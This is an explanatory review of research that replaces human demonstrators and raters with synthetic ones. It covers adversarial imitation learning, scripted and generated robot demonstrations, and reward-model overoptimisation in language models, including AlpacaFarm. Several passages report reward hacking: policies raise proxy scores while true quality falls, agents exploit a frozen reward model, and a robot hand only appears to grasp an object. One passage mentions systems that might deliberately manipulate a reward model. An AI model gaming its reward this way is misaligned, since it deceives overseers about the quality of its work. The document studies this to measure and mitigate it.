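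3. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on a reward that rises with D.

If the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Otherwise, any difference between the two can affect the reward, even one that doesn't matter for the task. If a person always pauses before reaching for a door handle and the agent doesn't, the discriminator can use the missing pause to identify the agent.

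### Why a trained agent usually demonstrates

Researchers who develop imitation methods often test them on recordings of an agent trained on the true reward. This is odd, since imitation learning is meant for tasks whose reward is hard to write down. But like scripted labels, these recordings cost little to produce, make results easy to score, and let researchers set their quality. *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), for example, tests its method on demonstrations that are 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% optimal. Some simulated bodies are also hard for people to control, such as a humanoid, whose joints nobody can easily steer all by hand.

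Open datasets of human demonstrations were also scarce. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) describes this scarcity as an obstacle to judging progress in the field, and its researchers released their own datasets.

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues warned that testing only on synthetic demonstrations could favour algorithms that perform poorly with human ones. The practice continued in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024), for which researchers trained an agent on each task's built-in reward and recorded ten demonstrations from it.

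### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues tested which of the many variations on adversarial imitation help. They wrote one program with more than 50 design choices, from the reward formula to the size of each network, and used it to train over 500,000 agents. Most of the agents came from two large experiments that combined the options at random. The team trained over 120,000 agents in the first, then dropped the clearly bad options and trained over 250,000 more in the second. They compared options by the 95th-percentile score among the agents that used each one, which is roughly the score a researcher would get by trying 13 random combinations and keeping the best.

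The agents learned ten tasks, each from 11 demonstrations. Five tasks involved walking or running bodies, and the other five used a simulated five-fingered hand. For two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, the team had demonstrations from both people and a trained agent. To make learning harder, the team kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, so 11 demonstrations of 200 steps each left about 110 steps to learn from.

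The paper reports scores on a scale where 1 is the demonstrator's own score. The human demonstrators scored much lower than the trained agent, so the table converts the results of the second large experiment back into approximate points of true reward.

| | Door, trained agent | Door, people | Hammer, trained agent | Hammer, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations themselves | 2,882 | 796 | 12,794 | 3,071 |
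| Learners, 95th percentile | 2,600 | 650 | 16,200 | 3,600 |
| Learners, 99th percentile | 3,000 | 1,900 | 17,600 | 9,900 |
| Best learner | 3,350 | 3,100 | 18,700 | 18,300 |

With the best combination of settings, learners did almost as well from human demonstrations as from the trained agent's. But far fewer combinations worked with human data, so the choice of settings mattered more. The best learner was also selected from about 25,000, so its result partly reflects luck, and the team could identify it only because they had the true reward.

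The best learners scored several times as high as the people they copied, probably because the human recordings ended earlier. People stopped when they considered the task done, which on the door task could be just before the reward reached its highest level. An agent has to continue for the full 200 steps and can keep collecting reward with the door wide open.

### Choices that changed with the demonstrator

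| Design choice | With the trained agent's demonstrations | With human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | ln D − ln(1 − D) | −ln(1 − D) |
| What the discriminator receives | Usually better with actions as well as positions | Better without actions |
| Regularisation | Useful on harder tasks | More useful still |
| Discriminator network | Size matters little | Smaller networks do better |

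Regularisation is any technique that stops a network from relying too much on small details of its training data. With about 110 recorded moments, a discriminator can easily memorise the demonstrator's quirks. Orsini and colleagues infer from the results that human quirks are easier to memorise than a trained agent's. Smaller networks and slower training, which both limit memorisation, also helped more with human data.

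The best regulariser changed too. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change between similar inputs, was among the best on every task with synthetic demonstrations, but PUGAIL did better with human ones. PUGAIL assumes that some of the agent's behaviour is already good, so the discriminator doesn't learn to reject all of it.

Synthetic data can easily dominate a recommendation that averages results across tasks. The paper's appendix lists the best settings across all ten tasks, but eight of those tasks used a trained agent's demonstrations, so the average mostly reflects them. The listed settings include the formula ln D − ln(1 − D), a discriminator that receives actions, and spectral normalisation, none of which was the best choice with human demonstrations.

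### Pauses, alternatives and endings

Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons for the reversals. When people pause to think, the recording shows the hand doing nothing for many steps and then taking the useful action once, all in nearly the same position. A learner that copies the most common action in that position will stay still. A person's next action may also depend on what they did earlier, but the learner sees only the current situation.

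People also solve the same task in different ways, some of which don't suit a robot. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. The operator can make this work, but the spoon tends to slip when a robot copies the grip. Removing only the failed recordings would therefore leave in successful ones that a robot can't reliably copy.

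Differences in length may explain why actions stopped helping. Human demonstrations vary in length, and some exceed 200 steps, while the agent's attempts always last 200. If a person takes 300 steps to open the door, the agent has to make the same movement about one and a half times as fast. Its hand can pass through the same positions, but only with different actions, so a discriminator that receives the actions will penalise a good copy.

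The same mismatch could explain why the best reward formula changed. With a perfect discriminator, each formula trains the agent to minimise a different divergence, a measure of how far its behaviour is from the demonstrator's. Suppose a person spends half of each demonstration reaching for the handle and half pulling the door, and stops recording once it is open. An agent that copies this well will finish early, so it might spend 45% of its time reaching, 45% pulling and 10% waiting beside the open door, which no demonstration shows.

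The formula ln D − ln(1 − D) corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all situations, where *p* is the agent's share of time in a situation and *q* is the person's. The agent spends 0.1 of its time waiting and the person spends none, so waiting contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which is infinite. This makes the whole divergence infinite, however well the agent opens the door.

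The formula −ln(1 − D) corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both the agent and the person with the average of the two. In this example, the average is 47.5% reaching, 47.5% pulling and 5% waiting. The calculation is

- agent against average: 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.475) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.021
- person against average: ln(0.5/0.475) = 0.051
- divergence: half the sum, or 0.036

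No share can be more than twice the average, so the result can never exceed ln 2, or 0.693. The difference matters when the measures have to rank several agents:

| Agent's time (reaching / pulling / waiting) | Jensen–Shannon | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|
| 45% / 45% / 10%: opens the door, then waits | 0.036 | Infinite |
| 100% / 0% / 0%: never pulls the door | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| 0% / 0% / 100%: only waits | 0.693 | Infinite |

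Of these agents, the one that never opens the door scores best on the unbounded measure, because it never does anything the person didn't do. The agent that opens the door and waits scores higher on the bounded measure.

A real discriminator is imperfect, so its penalties are finite, but they can still be large. If D is 0.001 while the agent waits, ln D − ln(1 − D) gives a reward of −6.9 per step. With −ln(1 − D), the reward for waiting is almost zero, and the agent keeps the reward for opening the door.

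A bias towards longer episodes doesn't explain the results on the door and hammer tasks, because every attempt lasts 200 steps whatever the agent does. The formula −ln(1 − D) has this bias because it is always positive, and the bias helps in tasks where a robot must avoid falling over.

The explanation based on bounded divergences is still a conjecture. Cutting off the trained agent's recordings as soon as the door opens would test it directly. If the preferred formula then changed, the cause would be when the demonstrations end, rather than some other difference between people and the agent.

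The evidence for the reversals comes from only two tasks. A third task, turning a pen, also had human data, but it was one very long recording that Orsini and colleagues couldn't use. Some of the hammer demonstrations scored so low that the team suspects they were failures. The human demonstrators weren't trying to maximise the score the team used to grade the learners, although the team considers it a reasonable measure of success.

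The human demonstrations also scored much lower than the trained agent's, so the experiment varies both the source of the demonstrations and their quality. Demonstrations from a half-trained agent that scored about 800 on the door task would have helped to separate the two effects. The conclusion that synthetic demonstrations are "not a good proxy for human data" is therefore well supported as a warning, but how often the reversals occur on other tasks is unknown.

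### When human demonstrations are easier to copy

On the door and hammer tasks, human demonstrations were harder to learn from. Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) found a large difference in the opposite direction in *SynthDemo-RL*, which trained a robot arm on simulated tasks such as moving a bowl to a plate. Their learner was a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained one copy on human demonstrations and another on synthetic ones, with 50 successful demonstrations per task and the same amount of training.

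A script produced the synthetic demonstrations. It read the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, and a separate network proposed ways to grasp them. The script then moved the arm through a series of points to approach, grasp, lift and place the object. When an attempt failed, a language model used the log and images to revise the plan.

| Group of tasks | Synthetic demonstrations | Human demonstrations | Synthetic, then reinforcement learning |
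|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 55.3% | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| Different objects | 69.8% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Different goals | 45.1% | 96.2% | 93.3% |
| Average | 56.7% | 97.7% | 96.0% |

To find the cause of the 41-point gap, Kingetsu and colleagues compared the movements on the spatial tasks. Commands to the arm were at or near the controller's maximum in 15.8% of moments in a typical synthetic demonstration and 2.7% in a typical human one. The synthetic movements also had almost twice as much jerk, meaning that their acceleration changed more abruptly. Jerk alone separated the two sets almost perfectly. Speed separated them less well, with a random synthetic demonstration faster than a random human one about 79% of the time.

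The team then limited the script to the speeds and rotations measured in human demonstrations and generated the dataset again. Commands no longer reached the maximum, and the excess jerk fell by about two-thirds. The success rate on the spatial tasks rose from 55.3% to 60.2%, still far below the 97.8% for human demonstrations. Eight of the ten tasks improved, but the 4.9-point gain is uncertain because results with the original synthetic data varied by about 5 points between training runs.

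Abrupt movement therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Reinforcement learning raised success on the spatial tasks to 96.2% without making the arm's commands any gentler, so a robot can succeed with jerky movements, though they may still be harder to learn from.

A difference in variety doesn't explain the gap either, because the synthetic demonstrations of each spatial task varied about as much as the human ones. The pretrained network's unfamiliarity with synthetic movements also doesn't explain it. Before any training on these tasks, the network predicted the original synthetic movements less accurately than human ones, but it predicted the slowed-down synthetic movements slightly more accurately than human ones.

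The shape of the path and the choice of grasp remain possible causes of the gap. Robots trained on the synthetic data took longer detours than people did. In the tasks with different objects, most of the gap came from three box-shaped items that were poorly suited to the script's usual grasp from above. Access to exact positions may also have contributed, because the script could base a movement on a difference of a few millimetres that the learner couldn't detect in camera images.

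The results are compatible with those of Orsini and colleagues because the two kinds of program have little in common. The trained agent is a neural network that chooses each action from the current situation, as the learner does, so another network can copy it easily. The script follows a fixed plan and uses information that its learner lacks. *Physical AI* describes planning programs as producing smoother and more direct movements than people, the reverse of what this script did. So results for one source of synthetic demonstrations may not hold for another.

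In some settings, a large amount of synthetic data works as well as real data. The same monograph reports that a model pretrained only on InternData-A1, a collection of 630,000 simulated robot recordings, performed as well as a model of the same design pretrained largely on recordings of real robots. According to the monograph, simulation works best where success depends mainly on geometry, as in grasping, and less well where it depends on friction and contact.

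Kingetsu and colleagues wanted a working robot rather than a simulation of human teachers, so even imperfect demonstrations were useful to them. They also tested 57 altered versions of the tasks, for which no human demonstrations existed. A model trained on people's demonstrations of the original tasks never succeeded on 27 of them. Reinforcement learning alone worked on only 10 of those 27, since an agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. When training began with synthetic demonstrations, the robot learned all 27.

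### Ten recordings become a thousand

A middle course is to record a few people and let a program adapt the recordings. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks. For most tasks, one operator recorded ten demonstrations, and the program generated 1,000 more for each version of the task. It works as follows:

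1. It cuts each recording into parts that each involve one object. Making coffee, for example, includes grasping a mug and placing it on the machine.
2. It puts the objects in new positions and picks a human recording to adapt.
3. It shifts and rotates each part of the recording so that the gripper moves relative to the object exactly as it did under human control.
4. It joins the parts with straight-line movements and runs the result in the simulator.
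5. It keeps the attempt if the task succeeds and discards it otherwise.

A robot trained on the ten original recordings threaded a needle 19% of the time, and one trained on 1,000 generated recordings did so 98% of the time. A robot trained on 1,000 successful replays of the ten originals, with small random errors added, succeeded 74% of the time, so the new object positions in the generated recordings accounted for part of the improvement.

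On several tasks, Mandlekar and colleagues also compared 200 generated demonstrations with 200 human ones, and in most cases robots trained on either set did about equally well. The script did much worse at matched amounts of data. Human movement may explain the difference, but the tasks and learners also differed. Although the two datasets were the same size, the generated one took less human effort because it needed only ten recordings. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, argues that judging such methods also requires comparisons that start from the same number of original demonstrations.

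The program keeps the human habits within each part of a recording, including the angle of approach, the choice of grasp, the pace and the moment when the gripper closes. A pause in the middle of a grasp would reappear in every copy of that grasp. Habits from different recordings can be incompatible. If one person holds a mug by the handle and another by the rim, each grip may need its own way of setting the mug down. For most tasks, the program therefore takes all parts of a new demonstration from the same original recording.

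Filtering by success changes how often each habit appears in the data. On a gear-assembly task, the program tried the ten original demonstrations about equally often, but more than 850 of the 1,000 successful results came from three of them. The filter also removes failures, so the data contain few examples of an operator recovering from a mistake. Some arrangements of objects are missing too, because they hardly ever lead to success. In a rough count for one version of a three-piece assembly task, the generated data covered only 43.5% of the possible arrangements.

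Demonstrations from less skilled operators lowered the robots' success rates surprisingly little. For a task that involves placing a square nut on a peg, the original demonstrations came from operators whom an earlier study had rated "better", "okay" or "worse". With the nut and peg close to their original positions, the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in all three cases. With more varied positions, they succeeded 73% of the time with the better operator's data and 59% with the worse operator's. The large number of examples may have compensated for the operators' weaknesses, and the success filter may have removed their worst attempts.

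The parts that the program adds can be harder to learn than the human ones. On a real robot, the team made the joining movements much slower for safety, and the robot stacked blocks in only 36% of trials. When the team used equally slow joins in simulation, success on one version of the stacking task fell from 99% to 69%. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect that the slow movements are hard to learn because little in the camera image explains them. Human pauses create the same difficulty. A learning method that copes better with several possible actions in one situation raised success on the real stacking task to 76%.

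Deliberate errors, by contrast, improved the data. The program adds a small random error to each movement. Without these errors, more of its needle-threading attempts succeeded (85% instead of 51%), but robots trained on the resulting data did much worse (59% instead of 98%). The errors probably help because they push the arm slightly off course, so the recording shows how to recover, which a flawless demonstration never does.

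Standard tools now include this method. The simulator described in *Isaac Lab* (2025) can use it to generate an effectively unlimited number of demonstrations from a single human one. When Mandlekar and colleagues also started from one recording, the robots did about as well as with ten on the three-piece assembly task but much worse on the nut task. The generated data is a limited substitute for human demonstrations in tests of imitation methods, because a thousand demonstrations made from ten recordings still show how one person did the task on ten occasions.

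## A reward model in place of human raters: measuring overoptimisation

A language model trained on a reward model's scores usually gives better answers at first. Overoptimisation begins when the answers get worse while the scores keep rising, much as the agents in Hero learned to collect reward from a frozen reward model without scoring in the game. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold reward model in place of human raters to study how far optimisation can go before it does harm, and whether researchers can predict that point.

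### The price of a curve

To find the turning point, researchers have to measure answer quality at many stages of optimisation and repeat this for reward models of different sizes. The changes between stages are small, so each measurement needs many comparisons. A win rate near 50% based on 2,500 human comparisons still has a standard error of one percentage point. Ten such measurements for each of eight reward models would take 200,000 comparisons, or about $260,000 at the $1.30 a pair that Banerjee and colleagues estimated. Training labels are a smaller problem because all the reward models can share one set, but every stage produces new answers to judge.

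### One reward model labels, another learns

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which had trained it to predict human preferences. The models that learned from it, called proxies, had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
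2. The gold model scored both answers, and the one with the higher score always got the label "better". This produced 100,000 comparisons.
3. The team trained each proxy on up to 90,000 of the comparisons and used the other 10,000 to check its predictions.
4. The team selected or trained for answers that a proxy scored highly, and the gold model scored the results.

Gao and colleagues had also tried drawing labels at random, with odds that depended on the gold scores, but the results were noisier.

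They used two methods for step 4. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the computer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which requires no further training. The second method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve.

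### Two formulas and their peaks

To draw that curve, the team needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the language model from where it started. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, averaged over the new model's answers. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is because an answer that scores higher than a share *u* of all answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely to be the final choice. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the formula. Gao and colleagues defined the distance *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these two formulas fitted the average gold score R:

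- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The original model's average score is 0, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation higher. The constant α (alpha) describes the early gain, and β (beta) describes how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain later. Both constants differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, they also depend on the proxy's size, while for reinforcement learning a single value of α worked for proxies of every size.

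At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α/(2β), and the peak score is α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so

d = exp(α/β − 1), and the peak score is βd, or β exp(α/β − 1).

One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. These are invented values, chosen to keep the numbers simple.

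| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the best of 60,000 answers is worse on average than the best of 10. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.75 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1.85 when d = e², or 7.39, which is a KL divergence of about 55.

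Reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial model than best-of-n sampling does before the benefit or the harm appears, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. The two methods look more alike when gold scores are plotted against proxy scores. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives the team tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

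### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new scores accurately. This is good evidence, because a researcher who tries enough formulas will find one that fits the data already collected. However, sampling sixty times as many answers increases the distance by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The formula for reinforcement learning had a weaker test. The team fitted the formula's constants to the early part of each curve and compared the prediction with the rest, but they had already seen the later results when they chose the formula.

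The constants for best-of-n, and β for reinforcement learning, also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the team could predict the peak score for each size. Larger proxies had a lower β and led to better answers. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter language model started with better answers and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

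Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise followed bell curves with equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score but never drop.

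### A judge with the learner's flaws

The experiment shows how a small reward model fails to copy a larger one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) justifies the same design on the grounds that a small proxy falls short of a large gold model much as a large proxy falls short of people. The design reproduces a difference in size, but the gold model and the proxies are all networks with the same GPT-3 design, so a proxy may learn the gold model's scores much more easily than it could learn what people value. If so, training on human labels would go wrong earlier than the curves suggest. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that strong correlation between reward models is a reason their results might not transfer.

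Flaws that the gold model and the proxy share are harder to detect. If both overrate long answers, training will make the answers longer and both scores will rise. Human readers would notice that the answers had got worse, but the experiment would record an improvement. The riddle may be an example of this. With n = 30,000, the proxy picked a wrong answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it at 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the right answer, "A sponge". One riddle can't show how common such errors are.

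The shape of the curve depends on where the proxy's errors lie. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. Such a proxy still ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n never makes the true result worse. The article also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on conditions under which quality rises steadily, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. A rise and fall measured with one neural network as the proxy and another as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee the same shape when the judge is a person.

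The gold model is also least trustworthy under heavy optimisation, the part of the curve that matters most. The answers there are unlike any that people compared when OpenAI trained the gold model, so its scores for them are extrapolations too. Those scores could be too high or too low, and the experiment alone cannot show which.

Finally, the gold model never contradicts itself, and its labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues consider the second point their main limitation. Real labels can differ from what people want, as when raters approved of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Training on such labels can go wrong even if the reward model copies them perfectly, and an experiment that treats the gold score as the truth can't measure this. They also warn that their formulas may fail for systems that, unlike theirs, can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

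### Noisy labels and ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the design with public models, which made it easy to reuse. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters and came from Pythia, a family of open language models. The results followed the same trends, so overoptimisation is not limited to OpenAI's models.

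Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the gold model's labels in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. Two raters who each made independent errors at that rate would agree on 62.5% of pairs, near the bottom of the 60–75% range the team cites for people. Without the flipped labels, overoptimisation was hard to see with best-of-n, which they ran up to n = 12,500. An experiment with perfectly consistent labels may therefore make a training method look safer than it would be with human labels.

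The team wanted to know whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. They trained five proxies on the same labels, varying the random starting values and the order of the data, and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose the five proxies score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another answer 2.5.

| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 2.5 |
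| Lowest score | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1 | 2.5 |

Averaging favours the first answer because of a single outlier, which may be a mistake that training can exploit. The other two rules favour the second. In the best-of-n experiments, neither led to overoptimisation, but averaging did when labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

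But the gold model scored all these results. An ensemble can catch a mistake that only one of the five proxies makes, but not a bias in the labels, because all five learn it. A gold model with that bias will also reward it in the final scoring. The random label flips don't test for this problem, since they have no pattern to learn.

The published examples do support part of the conclusion. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a model trained against a single proxy named the right one and put it 10 miles from the city centre, but then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The models trained with cautious ensembles were less repetitive, but gave wrong distances, ranging from about 43 to 70 miles. People would also judge the repetition to be bad, so at least some of the decline in gold scores reflects answers that people would find worse. It is less clear whether the gold model penalised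 the wrong distances enough.

### Other judges, other training methods

Direct alignment methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) skip the separate reward model and train the language model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

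Win rates again rose and then fell as the distance grew. When training allowed the model to move far from its starting point, it usually did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d*, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well, and Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula has that form. The results therefore support a rise and fall but don't show which of the two formulas describes it better. People labelled these summaries, so a gold model's labels can't have caused the pattern, although the judge was still a language model.

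Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, made the gold model and the proxies less alike. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and belonged to the Llama family, while the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and belonged to Qwen3. They asked how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe neatly. In a simplified mathematical model, where the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve, they proved that

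gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the gold scores, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so optimising harder does not help without more data.

Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak score grew roughly in line with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity increases by only 40% when M grows from 600 to 300,000. The pattern also held when the team sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels, mostly on pairs with similar scores. For the smallest proxy, though, ln M fitted the noisy results slightly better than its square root. The team leaves tests with human preferences to future work.

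The risk of taking all the models from one family is clearest in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It matched the votes on 79% of unseen pairs of human-written stories. Smaller Qwen3 models learned from its verdicts and then served as judges while other Qwen3 models learned to write stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before deciding, and others gave only a verdict.

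The reasoning judges matched the gold model's verdicts on existing stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, the writer's best stories got higher ratings from the gold model when the writer had trained with a verdict-only judge. Raychev and colleagues note that the gold model was also verdict-only, so the verdict-only judges may have resembled it in ways unrelated to good writing. For two of the eight comparisons, they also had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from each side. It preferred those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

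In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side opened with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time cannot notice this repetition, and neither can a human rater who reads only one pair, though a person who read twenty of the stories would notice at once. The way an experiment collects judgements can therefore hide some flaws, whoever gives the judgements.

### Checks against human ratings

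Before Gao and colleagues measured how quality rises and then falls with optimisation, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had seen the same pattern in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained language models to different degrees against a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. Dubois and colleagues later found overoptimisation with human labels too.

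Work with human labellers also supports two of Gao and colleagues' side findings. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged summaries from best-of-n and from reinforcement learning to be similar in quality when the reward model gave them the same average score, though reinforcement learning had moved the model farther to reach that score. These comparisons predate the two formulas, and Gao and colleagues don't report fitting either formula to them.

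The closest test of a formula against human ratings is Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They used existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. Instead of training a model, they gave more weight to texts that a proxy scored highly and calculated how much the average human rating rose. They predicted the gain as

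A × √KL + B × KL

which is the best-of-n formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β. After estimating A and B from 30% of the texts, they predicted the gain on the rest. For summaries rated by people, the average gain at a KL divergence of 0.10 was 0.215 and the average error 0.017. Leaving out the second term raised the error to 0.031.

This supports only the early part of the curve. The main tests stopped at a KL divergence of 0.10 and some additional ones at 0.20, while choosing the better of two answers already gives 0.19. The peak in the worked example above is at 4.00. Choi and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any relation between proxy and human ratings takes this form when the change is small enough, so a good fit there is little evidence about larger changes. They trained one language model with DPO, but a second reward model graded it.

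None of these studies fits Gao and colleagues' formulas to human ratings on both sides of a peak. Doing so for a single reward model need not be too expensive. Best-of-n requires no further training, and collecting 2,500 human comparisons at each of ten values of n would cost about 32,500 dollars at the price used earlier.

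## Language models in place of annotators: AlpacaFarm

A gold reward model can label any number of answers, but its labels reflect a single fixed set of preferences. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues instead prompted commercial language models to simulate a group of human raters. They ran the whole experiment twice, once with simulated labels and grading and once with human labels and grading. The two versions ranked training methods in almost the same order. But a simulated annotator gave a false picture of how far training could keep improving a model, even though it agreed with people as well as another person did. The team had to add random errors to its labels to correct this.

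### Thirteen annotators and a coin

The team first trained LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate 10,000 example answers. The model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and the labellers chose the better answer in each pair.

AlpacaFarm used 13 simulated annotators, each a different combination of model and prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. The prompts differed in their format, their examples and the number of pairs of answers they covered at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts included an instruction to favour long or short answers. Simulated annotators often picked whichever answer came first, so the team randomised the order. ChatGPT also tended to reply that neither answer was better, so the team made words such as "Neither" less likely in its output.

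To imitate people's inconsistency, the program also flipped 25% of the training labels. It did this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, which are wrong half the time. The team therefore paid for only the other half, which cut the price from $12 to $6 per 1,000 comparisons, while human labels cost $300 per 1,000.

The human raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of 34 candidates, the researchers kept the 16 whose answers on a 25-question test best matched their own. They later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, and they report that 13 raters produced the final results. The human ratings used as the standard were therefore not fully independent of the researchers' preferences or GPT-4's judgments.

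To grade a trained model, the team collected its answers to 805 instructions, such as "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression", and measured how often a judge preferred them to Davinci003's answers. The simulated judges were the same 13 annotators without the flips.

### Two rankings

The table gives these win rates in percent. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and expert iteration trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers. The team did not train the last four models, so only the judges differ between their two scores.

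| Model | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Imitation of 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Imitation of 10,000 examples (starting model) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Imitation of the preferred answers | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
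| LLaMA 7B, untrained | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.98. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve, since any sensible judge would rank GPT-4 above an untrained LLaMA. Among the six models the team trained, the correlation was 0.94.

People and the simulated judges ranked two pairs of models in opposite orders. People preferred the model that had imitated 10,000 examples to the one that had imitated 52,000, while the simulated judges preferred the latter. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so this may be chance. People also narrowly preferred PPO to ChatGPT, while the simulated judges put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead. Dubois and colleagues don't consider this a major mistake, because nobody expects a 7-billion-parameter model to beat ChatGPT. They had asked ChatGPT for short answers,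 and they think that is why it did badly with people. But the simulated judges saw short answers too, so length doesn't explain why the two kinds of judge differed. The simulated judges may have favoured answers from the model that powered them, and ChatGPT powered four of the 13. GPT-4 also did better with simulated judges than with people, while all six of the team's own models did worse.

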